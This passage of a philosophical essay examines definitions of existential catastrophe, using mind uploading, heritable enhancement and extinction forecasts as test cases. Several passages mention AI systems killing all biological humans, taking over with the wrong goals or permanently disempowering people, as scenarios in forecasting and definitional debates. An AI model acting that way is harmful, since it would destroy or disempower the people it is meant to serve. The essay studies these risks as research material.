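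The benchmark requires extinction to be very bad, which Greaves assumes for simplicity. Suppose a pessimist thinks suffering will outweigh happiness, so the future is worth −10 and extinction 0. With α at 0.5, the right side of the formula is −5. A reform that improved the future from −10 to −7 would "lose" −3, which is more than −5, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. That result is absurd, and Greaves accepts that people with such views need a different benchmark. For someone who welcomes extinction because humans harm animals, she suggests measuring catastrophes against the value of human lives alone.

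### Why potential comes to the same thing

Greaves considers what "potential" could mean in definitions like Bostrom's and Ord's and concludes that the only useful reading makes it the same as expected value.

Potential might mean the value of the best future still possible. One problem with this reading is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. A more practical problem arises if a dictatorship has a 99% chance of lasting until humans die out. Because it still has a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best possible future is as good as before, and on this reading no potential has been lost.

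Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible course. Greaves objects that people fear some catastrophes because they don't expect humanity to follow that course. A world dictatorship, for example, looks much less alarming if we assume that everyone, including the dictator, will behave as well as possible.

That leaves the expected value of the future, given how people are likely to behave. The argument is convincing about what researchers should measure, but less convincing about what "potential" means. We say that a gifted music student who never practises has great potential without meaning that she will probably play well. Anyone who keeps this ordinary sense of the word will have to explain why the 99% dictatorship is a catastrophe.

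In a footnote, Greaves considers whether "existential" is still the right word, since many of the events her definition covers do not obviously concern anything's existence. She has some sympathy with the complaint, but replies that if it is right, researchers should rename the concept, which would still need a definition. One could also say that the concept concerns the existence of a flourishing future. She keeps the term for continuity with earlier work.

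The objection from self-modification assumes that an existential risk must threaten the existence of some definite thing. If "existential" is only a label that researchers inherited, the objector cannot justify this assumption by appealing to the name.

### Uploading in numbers

To apply the definition to uploading, suppose the future is now worth 40, extinction is worth 0 and α is 0.5, so an existential catastrophe must reduce the future's expected value by more than 20. Everyone then uploads. If the uploads are conscious, the future is worth 100, because they live long and well. If they are not, it is worth 0. Someone who is 90% confident that uploads are conscious would say that uploading raises the expected value to 90. At 10% confidence, the expected value falls to 10, a loss of 30, which makes uploading an existential catastrophe.

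| Confidence that uploads are conscious | Expected value after uploading | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | +50 | Existential eucatastrophe |
| 60% | 60 | +20 | Neither |
| 40% | 40 | 0 | Neither |
| 10% | 10 | −30 | Existential catastrophe |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the existing value of humanity's future. The origin of life may have been one, and she lists human enhancement as a possible future example.

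In this example, uploading is a catastrophe below 20% confidence and, if a eucatastrophe requires a gain of at least 40, a eucatastrophe at 80% or above. If α were 0.9, a loss would have to exceed 36 to count as a catastrophe, so uploading at 10% confidence, with its loss of 30, would no longer qualify. The loss would be just as bad, which suggests that decision-makers should look at its size and not at the label.

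Someone who values only embodied human life would assign a world of uploads a value of 0, whether or not the uploads are conscious. By her values, universal uploading loses the full 40, so she calls it an existential catastrophe at any level of confidence and any α below 1. She can accept every figure in the table's first column and still reject all the others. Further research on consciousness would not change her mind, although it could settle the matter between two people who disagree only about whether uploads feel anything.

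The results also depend on what people already expect. Suppose everyone with 90% confidence comes to think that universal uploading is 98% likely. The future is then worth about 89, since a future without uploading would still be worth 40. Uploading would add only 1, so it would no longer be a eucatastrophe. But a permanent ban would reduce that value by 49, more than half of 89, so it would be an existential catastrophe. The same ban would have reduced the value by almost nothing when uploading was only a remote prospect. Greaves points out this asymmetry in general terms. It arises from comparing events with current expectations, and it gives advocates of a technology an incentive to persuade everyone that the technology is inevitable.

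People could be 90% confident that uploads would be conscious, all upload, and turn out to be wrong. By Greaves's preferred definition, universal uploading would then have been a eucatastrophe on the evidence they had, which is an uncomfortable thing to say about the end of all conscious life from Earth. She also allows a definition based on the value actually lost, which would make uploading a catastrophe whatever anyone had believed. But this definition has odd results too. Helping a stranger across the road could slightly change who is later born and so lead to a permanent dictatorship a century afterwards, and the help would then count as an existential catastrophe.

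Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the discomfort differently, because they had objective probabilities in mind rather than anyone's evidence. Presumably the way computers and minds work already determines whether an upload would be conscious. If so, the objective probability that it would be is 0 or 1, and uploading either adds 60 or destroys everything. This describes what happened more naturally, but a government that doesn't know which outcome to expect would still have to decide on its evidence.

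### Whether the objection has only moved

Under Greaves's definition, someone who cares only about welfare doesn't have to settle what it takes for humanity to survive. They need to know how many beings there will be and how good their lives will be. Total welfare doesn't depend on whether those beings are *Homo sapiens* or count as humanity in some other sense.

The formula is harder to apply for the conservative who loves humanity as a particular thing, because the value she places on a world of uploads depends on whether humanity has survived in it. If nothing settles whether it has, then nothing settles whether that world is worth 100 or 0 to her, and the formula has no definite number to use. Like Alpha at the machine, she has no hidden fact to assign a probability to.

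For some people, then, the objection now applies to the value function V instead of the definition of "existential catastrophe". This is still progress, because only people who value humanity's survival in itself now have to work out what humanity is. The old definitions required everyone to do so, including people whose values gave them no reason to care about the answer. Other people's disagreements about self-modification become disagreements about ethics or about facts, such as whether uploads feel pain.

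A critic may reply that the ethics is the difficult part. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". People care about different things, and in the example someone had to decide that a world of conscious uploads is worth 100.

One response is to average over moral doubt as we would over any other doubt. Suppose a minister is 90% sure that uploads are conscious, but thinks there is a 50% chance that their lives matter as much as embodied ones and a 50% chance that they are worth nothing. Uploading is then worth 45 to her, slightly more than the present 40. But Cremer and Kemp note that it is disputed whether moral theories can be compared on one scale, and that once someone assumes large future populations, these methods tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh its rivals. For example, if uploads could be copied until their world was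 worth 10,000, the minister would value uploading at 90 even if she gave their lives only a 1% chance of mattering.

### Whose values fill the blank

Torres's revised definition, Definition #3, puts people's values into the description of the victims by counting only populations "that we care about". The catastrophe has to be global, affect all later generations, and either kill its victims or permanently ruin their quality of life. The definition handles the wise successor species as well as the fanatical uploads, because people would want humanity to become the wise species.

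A footnote extends the group to populations we *would* care about if we knew about them. This guards against some mistakes. People might care about a society of uploads only because they falsely believe that the uploads have feelings. The condition could be extended further, to what people would care about if they knew *all* the relevant facts. Even then, the woman who values embodied life would still disagree with someone who values only welfare, so "we" still needs explaining. Caring about a population is also a poor measure of how much its existence adds. Parents may care deeply about edited descendants and still think that the editing removed most of what was good in the world. Greaves's definition allows for this because it measures the size of the loss.

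Cremer and Kemp object to value-based definitions in general, including the expected-value one. If "value" and "potential" are left undefined, they argue, researchers will supply their own views, perhaps without realising it. *The Precipice*, their example, leaves humanity's potential undefined but describes it at length in terms of settling space and transcending human limits. It also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, though someone who values virtue, freedom or equality might not see why. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's explicit commitment to technological maturity is at least easier to notice and reject.

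Cremer and Kemp also object to the order of Ord's plan. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first, and then to hold a "Long Reflection", a collective discussion of what its potential is. They argue that people cannot know which risks threaten their potential until they know what it is. They anticipate the reply that nearly everyone would want to avoid a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike, whatever the Reflection concluded. That reply doesn't extend to uploading, because society would have to decide whether to allow it before the Reflection took place, and permanently uploading everyone would settle much of what the Reflection was supposed to discuss.

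They also complain that the definitions are too ambiguous for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat, because they leave open how much value must be lost and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves's formula solves part of this problem, since two researchers who agree on V, α and the evidence should get the same result, but it doesn't help them agree on V.

*Whose Survival?* (Højme, 2019) raises the problem of who gets left out. Højme asks what values could be shared by all the beings that Bostrom's broad sense of humanity might include, and who decides. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent AI might help work out what people value, with humans reviewing its conclusions. Højme points out that if humans have to approve the answer, their disagreements will resurface during the review.

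Højme also imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth in six months, with spacecraft as the only escape. The seats would probably go to the rich, the powerful and the well connected rather than to a diverse sample of humanity. By Greaves's definition, this might not be an existential catastrophe, because the colonists' descendants could recover most of the future's value. The same could be true of uploading if only the wealthy could afford it and everyone else died out.

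Højme draws on Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who argued that universal ideas such as "humanity" suppress whatever doesn't fit them, and concludes that the concern with existential risk neglects actual lives. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that avoiding existential catastrophe is all that matters, but it is weaker against the definition, because V can give great weight to people alive now or to how fairly the survivors were chosen. The formula also doesn't require values that everyone shares, since one person can apply it with her own. A government that wants to act for everybody does need some agreement on values, and the formula doesn't answer Højme's question of who decides.

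### A vote about extinction

This problem came up in March 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked users to vote on whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett explained in a footnote that "we" meant Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds with flourishing digital minds.

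On 18 March, William Kiely objected that the footnote completely changed the question, because under it, an AI killing every biological human and carrying on by itself would not count as extinction. He ignored the footnote and voted on what he took to be the ordinary meaning. Tremlett considered a revision under which a world with morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, while a world that belonged to an intelligent AI with no consciousness or moral value would count as extinction.

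Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that building judgements about moral value into the question was not ideal. He thought it might work for moral realists, who believe there are moral facts to discover, but that anti-realists could disagree forever about what counts as extinction. He also asked whether an AI system in which one small component had a little moral value would be enough to turn extinction into survival.

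His second point is a stronger objection to Tremlett's revision than to a definition by lost value. If survival requires moral value, someone has to decide how much is enough, and a trace of it could change the answer from "extinct" to "not extinct". In Greaves's formula, a trace of value raises the expected value only slightly. The formula still has a threshold at α, but we can see how far an outcome is from it.

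Cotton-Barratt preferred to contrast work that makes it more likely that there is any future at all, or that humans control it, with work that improves the futures that humans or AIs control. People could then vote without first agreeing on which beings matter, although different voters would still mean different things by "improve".

An edit to *Announcing*, the post that had introduced the vote, covered another awkward case, in which conscious AIs live good lives but killed all the humans at some point in the past. This is not extinction under the vote's definition, and the edit called that "a feature not a bug" for the purposes of the week. One commenter below the post ranked possible futures from best to worst without using the word "extinction". A human dictator ranked above humans dying out while other primates survived. A takeover by AIs with the wrong goals ranked below the destruction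 of all life on Earth, on the assumption that friendlier aliens might then settle the area. The commenter then asked which line in the list marked extinction. The ranking was enough to choose between the futures without that line.

People who want a single probability of extinction can't easily avoid deciding what counts as extinction. In a live discussion during the same week, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because he would count surviving AIs as survivors. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that such AIs would probably be neither alive nor morally important, and put the chance at about 90% without a global moratorium. They also disagreed about what AI is likely to do, so their definitions don't explain the whole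 gap. But even if they had agreed about what would happen, their definitions could have led them to very different figures.

### Words like "harm"

A defender can reply that many useful words involve value judgements. Parents and doctors may disagree about whether withholding a cochlear implant would harm a deaf child, but agree that breaking the child's leg would. People don't conclude from such disagreements that "harm" is incoherent or that doctors should stop trying to avoid it.

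Bernard Williams called words such as "brave" and "brutal" thick because they both describe and evaluate, unlike thin words such as "right" and "wrong", which only evaluate. "Risk" may also be thick. Researchers on a project summarised by CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, argued that risk and safety cannot be reduced to purely descriptive concepts. Some risk researchers disagree and treat risk as an objective property of the world. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* quotes the risk analyst Stan Kaplan on a committee that the Society for Risk Analysis appointed to define the word. After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author define risk in his own way and explain the definition clearly, and the field continued to assess risks.

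This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it is less reassuring about the concept's practical use, because the concept of harm is most useful where most people's judgements agree. Most people would agree about an asteroid strike, as they do about the broken leg. Universal uploading is more like the implant, on which they disagree, except that everyone would have to live with the result.

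Thick words also carry a danger that Segerdahl (2018) describes. Showing that a practice involves murder or exploitation looks like description, yet it seems to establish at once that the practice is wrong. "Existential catastrophe" could work the same way. A campaigner might show that uploading would end every human body, call that extinction, call extinction an existential catastrophe, and so appear to have proved that uploading is terrible without discussing what an upload's life is worth. Greaves's definition prevents this because it requires an estimate of the value lost before anyone can apply the label. It also stops an enthusiast from declaring uploading safe merely because intelligent life would continue.

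### Definitions without values

Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language, and people with different values might agree more easily on whether a descriptive definition applied.

Greaves is not persuaded by either consideration. Scientists can study particular events, such as a permanent takeover by an AI-assisted dictatorship, in descriptive terms and leave it to others to decide whether these events are existential catastrophes. A descriptive definition would also only change what people disagree about. Suppose "existential catastrophe" meant the end of all conscious life from Earth. The woman who values embodied life would agree that no such catastrophe had occurred if the uploads were conscious, but she would say that something just as bad had happened.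 With an evaluative definition, she and her opponents would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about whether uploading was one. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either way of framing the disagreement.

She does think that adding some description to an evaluative definition can help focus attention on the cases that matter in practice. For example, her preferred definition requires the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, it would cover an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, and everything returns to normal after the sadist dies. But as Torres had pointed out in 2015, the condition, strictly applied, also excludes a disaster that cripples civilisation for a billion years before people recover, and hardly anyone would want to exclude that.

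Cremer and Kemp would go further and separate the scientific study of how likely human extinction and global catastrophes are from the inquiry into how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. They admit that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, but think clear definitions and stated assumptions can reduce the problem. They also point out that the media have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although he meant something much broader.

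Their proposal works very well for asteroids and pandemics. For self-modification, a single figure for "human extinction" would cover both a plague that killed everyone and a world in which everyone had uploaded and was enjoying it. Researchers could avoid this by separately estimating three probabilities: that no biological humans will be alive in 2300, that no conscious beings descended from humans will be, and that people will have died in large numbers along the way. The woman who values embodied life would look mainly at the first figure, and someone who cares only about welfare would look mainly at the second. Neither would have to accept the other's definition of a catastrophe to use the research.

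## When the unclear cases affect forecasts and decisions

People who disagree about what humanity is can still agree that it has gone extinct if an asteroid or a pandemic kills everyone and leaves no successors. ÓhÉigeartaigh uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, which causes no problem for such disasters.

Such agreement is more likely about the near future, where, as Mogensen noted, there are fewer hard cases. He made this point while choosing a date for the question of how well the future would go if humanity were still around then. Even if the date is near, everything that happens after it, including in the far future, counts towards the value of surviving until then.

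Researchers who work on near-term dangers can therefore leave the hard cases unresolved. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) survey technical research that might keep artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. They focus on extinction partly because it is concrete and most people agree that it matters. They ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computer emulations of human minds still ran. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer hardly affects most present-day approaches to safety, though they say it could become important later.

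Their argument about human fragility suggests that the unclear cases might affect decisions once there are many emulations. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI system that transformed the Earth, and that nobody could stop, would probably remove one of these conditions unless its makers took great care. Emulations would need electricity and cooling instead. While there are no emulations, keeping humanity safe means keeping the planet fit for human bodies, whatever one thinks of emulations. If there were billions of them, engineers would have to know which set of conditions to protect first.

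### How forecasts count a world of uploads

Forecasters cannot so easily leave open what counts as extinction, because a prediction about it needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known attempt to forecast such risks, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with good records on short-range questions) spent four months explaining their estimates to each other, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

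The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records so far do not show which group to believe.

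According to Rose Hadshar, the question about AI asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". For 2100, the median superforecaster answered 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%.

For two other questions, about the year of extinction and the number of people yet to be born, Bridget Williams reports how the organisers defined "humans". They had to be biological creatures and meet at least one of three conditions:

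- They descend from people alive in 2022 through a chain of live births.
- They could mate with people from 2022 and produce viable offspring.
- At least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify them as *Homo*.

Uploads are not biological creatures, so under this definition humanity would be extinct in a world of uploads, however well they lived. Edited people still count as human because they descend from people alive in 2022, even if the two groups could no longer have children together. The grazing animals that never speak would count for the same reason. In the two-century case, humanity would therefore survive the fifth generation and end in year 200.

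If "human" means the same thing in the AI question, a world with ten billion uploads and 4,000 people with bodies would fall below the threshold. It would be unclear whether AI had caused this if people had chosen to upload using technology that AI designed.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a similar rule. On its question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, 1,285 forecasters gave a community estimate of 1%. The question counts biological creatures who descend from the humans of about 2000 through live births from mothers, or who could have viable offspring with them. It explicitly excludes AIs, emulated minds and engineered beings of another species who grew up in artificial wombs. Suppose two sisters have the same edited genome, and neither could have children with anyone from the year 2000. If one was born to a mother and the other came from an artificial womb,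 the question counts only the first as human, and there is no panel of professors who could decide to count the second.

A question on the prediction market Manifold, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, takes the opposite approach to uploads. It counts as humanity any non-biological successors "that biological humans voluntarily turned into". Under this rule, humanity would survive the two-century case, but an AI that had replaced everyone would not count as humanity.

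An invented example shows when the choice of definition starts to matter. Suppose a forecaster assigns these probabilities to a disaster that leaves no successors and to a world in which everyone has uploaded and is conscious:

| By | Disaster | Everyone has uploaded | Extinction if uploads are not human | Extinction if uploads are human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2100 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1% |
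| 2500 | 4% | 30% | 34% | 4% |

The definition barely affects her estimate for 2100, but it largely determines her estimate for 2500. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected human extinction in the year 15,000 and the median expert in 6261. As Williams notes, participants disagreed about whether posthuman beings would emerge. Someone who expected everyone to upload happily in the year 3000 would have had to give the same answer as someone who expected a nuclear war to kill everyone that year. The median superforecaster also predicted 500 billion future humans. That figure excludes uploads, so it is a poor measure of what is at stake for anyone who thinks uploads matter.

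Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about existential risk this century. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at about 3.3% by 2120, while the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from the same cause at 0.01% by 2100. These figures are not directly comparable, because existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. But the superforecasters also gave only a 0.8% chance to an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a pandemic could hardly destroy humanity's potential without killing that many. Ord and the superforecasters must therefore disagree about how likely severe pandemics are, as well as about definitions. The definition could matter more for AI, which might permanently deprive people of control over their future without killing any of them.

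A later project brought sceptics together with people worried about AI. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, a member explains that the project asked mainly about "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse would be unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. Universal uploading might leave no biological population but an economy larger than today's.

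In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The main reasons it gives for the gap are disagreements about how soon very capable AI will arrive, what goals it will have, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond, not about whether uploads are human.

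*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and people's influence over their collective future, rather than combining them into one figure. The permanent loss of any of these counts as existential. More than one loss can happen in the same future, so adding their probabilities can count that future more than once. If biological extinction had a probability of 2%, irreversible collapse 3% and permanent disempowerment 10%, the probability of at least one would be between 10% and 15%, depending on the overlap.

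In a world of uploads, biological humans have not survived, but civilisation may be more capable than ours. Whether people have lost their influence depends on whether the uploads are those people, or at least count as human. The paper's combined figure would count this world as a catastrophe unless someone first revised the definition to allow for successors. With separate figures, a reader who welcomes uploads can at least see which number to question.

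### Where the advice differs

Nobody can yet upload a human being. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map in *Nature* of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections between neurons. A human brain has more than a million times that volume, and a map of connections is not a working mind. Some patients have brain implants, but these mostly read signals and do not replace tissue. Also in 2025, Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 256 implanted electrodes had let a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer almost without delay, and no theory of personal survival implies that he died when surgeons put them in.

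Governments and donors can nevertheless decide now whether to fund research on uploading. Someone who cares only about conscious lives going well has reason to fund it if uploads would probably be conscious. Someone who cares about preserving *Homo sapiens* may also have a reason, because viruses that infect people cannot infect a computer program. If a pandemic killed everyone else, a few hundred uploads with human genomes on file might later be able to grow new people. This second person would object only to a programme that ended with everybody leaving their bodies. Two people with opposite views of what humanity is could therefore approve the same grant, though they might disagree about later ones.

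On heritable enhancement, someone who values the survival of the human species and someone who values well-being and moral agency could agree to permit an edit that prevents a fatal childhood disease and to forbid one that makes children incapable of disobedience. They would disagree about an edit that gave children a new sense and much longer lives but left them unable to reproduce with unedited people. The first would ban it, while the second would consider the loss of fertility with outsiders an inconvenience and want regulators to look at how the children's lives are likely to go.

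Whether to welcome artificial successors depends heavily on what happens to humans. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine that the Earth has become uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They suggest leaving behind silicon successors, AI systems with as much knowledge as possible and typical human behavioural dispositions, but not uploads of particular people. These successors would take nothing from anyone, so even someone who thought humanity had ended could be glad of them. Faggella's "worthy successor" is different because it would take over decisions about the future from people who were still alive.

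### The charge of pro-extinctionism

A person who says "I oppose human extinction" might take either side in any of these disputes, so Torres considers the statement meaningless until the speaker defines "human extinction". Torres calls the view that our species should go extinct "pro-extinctionism" and applies the label to leading transhumanists and longtermists, arguing that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans.

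In the essay for Tech Policy Press, Torres accuses these writers of two linguistic tricks: defining "humanity" to include posthuman descendants, and opposing only final extinction, which leaves no successors, while caring little about terminal extinction. Torres thinks many outsiders don't realise what they are agreeing to.

The people Torres names do not all want the same thing. When an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but he would rather keep his body than have a computer program simulate him. Shiller openly argues for engineering humanity's extinction, so he is not using an unusual definition to disguise his view. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice humanity for superintelligences that cared about each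 other and had fun, if this were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get them. He did not say that either condition holds. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky thus opposes building, at least for now, the kind of machine that Faggella hopes will inherit the future, and calling them both pro-extinctionists obscures this disagreement.

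Bostrom's 2013 paper states its broad definition of "humanity" and gives reasons for it, so the charge of trickery is hard to support. But a donor who sees only an appeal to prevent human extinction will not have read the definition, and Torres is right that such a donor could end up paying for something she opposes. An organisation could prevent this by stating whether it would regard a world of flourishing uploads, with no human bodies left, as a success.

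Torres's classification also relies on a prediction about whether posthumans would crowd out ordinary humans. Someone may want the two to coexist and expect both to last. If that expectation is wrong, the mistake is dangerous, but the person still doesn't want humans to die out.

*Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises what its author calls the ideology of successionism. One commenter replied that anyone who says what makes humans valuable has to allow that replacing them might be best. The commenter agreed that many versions of successionism are obviously bad and that people should think very carefully before making irreversible changes, but considered it illegitimate to rule out every version now. A conservative like Cohen, who would keep a valuable thing even when a better one is available, would reject the commenter's first claim.

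### Waiting before changes that nobody can undo

People on both sides of this dispute can accept that irreversible changes call for caution. People who keep their bodies for another fifty years can still upload afterwards, but if everyone uploaded and the uploads felt nothing, the change might be impossible to reverse.

The earlier numerical example of uploading illustrates how much a government could gain by waiting. The future was worth 40 if people kept their bodies, 100 if they all became conscious uploads and 0 if the uploads were unconscious. A government that is 60% confident that uploads would be conscious can expect 60 from uploading everyone now. If it waits and research settles the question, it can upload everyone if uploads would be conscious and nobody if they wouldn't. The expected value is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, a gain of 16. If the research has only an even chance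 of succeeding, and the government uploads everyone anyway if the research fails, the gain is 8.

These gains assume that waiting carries no risk. Suppose that each century in biological bodies carries a 1% risk of an extinction that uploading would have prevented. Even if the research is sure to succeed eventually, waiting is better only if the answer comes within about 23 centuries, or a little over two if the risk is 10% a century. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. That is a strong reason to wait if uploading everyone is more dangerous than staying biological, and to hurry if it is less dangerous.

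Delay could also do great harm to people alive now. About 60 million people die each year, so if people can survive uploading, a century's delay could lead to around six billion preventable deaths. If they cannot survive it, uploading everyone would kill everyone. A society could reduce the harm from waiting by letting dying people upload if they wish, while most of the population stays as it is. If the procedure fails, a patient with a week to live loses little time, and the species is no worse off.

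Delaying universal uploading helps only with questions that people might be able to answer later, such as whether uploads feel anything. If a government promised to wait until everyone agreed about what matters, the delay would probably never end, and it would amount to the permanent ban that Bostrom thinks could itself be an existential catastrophe. A moratorium is easier to defend if the government states which factual question it wants answered and sets a date to review the decision.

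Slow changes are harder to delay, because there may be no single irreversible step. A society that edits its children could store unedited embryos, and one whose members upload their minds could require a million people to keep their bodies. These measures would keep it possible to go back, but people would also have to be willing to do so. Critch and Krueger point out that humanity could fail to prevent its own extinction despite being able to at every point.
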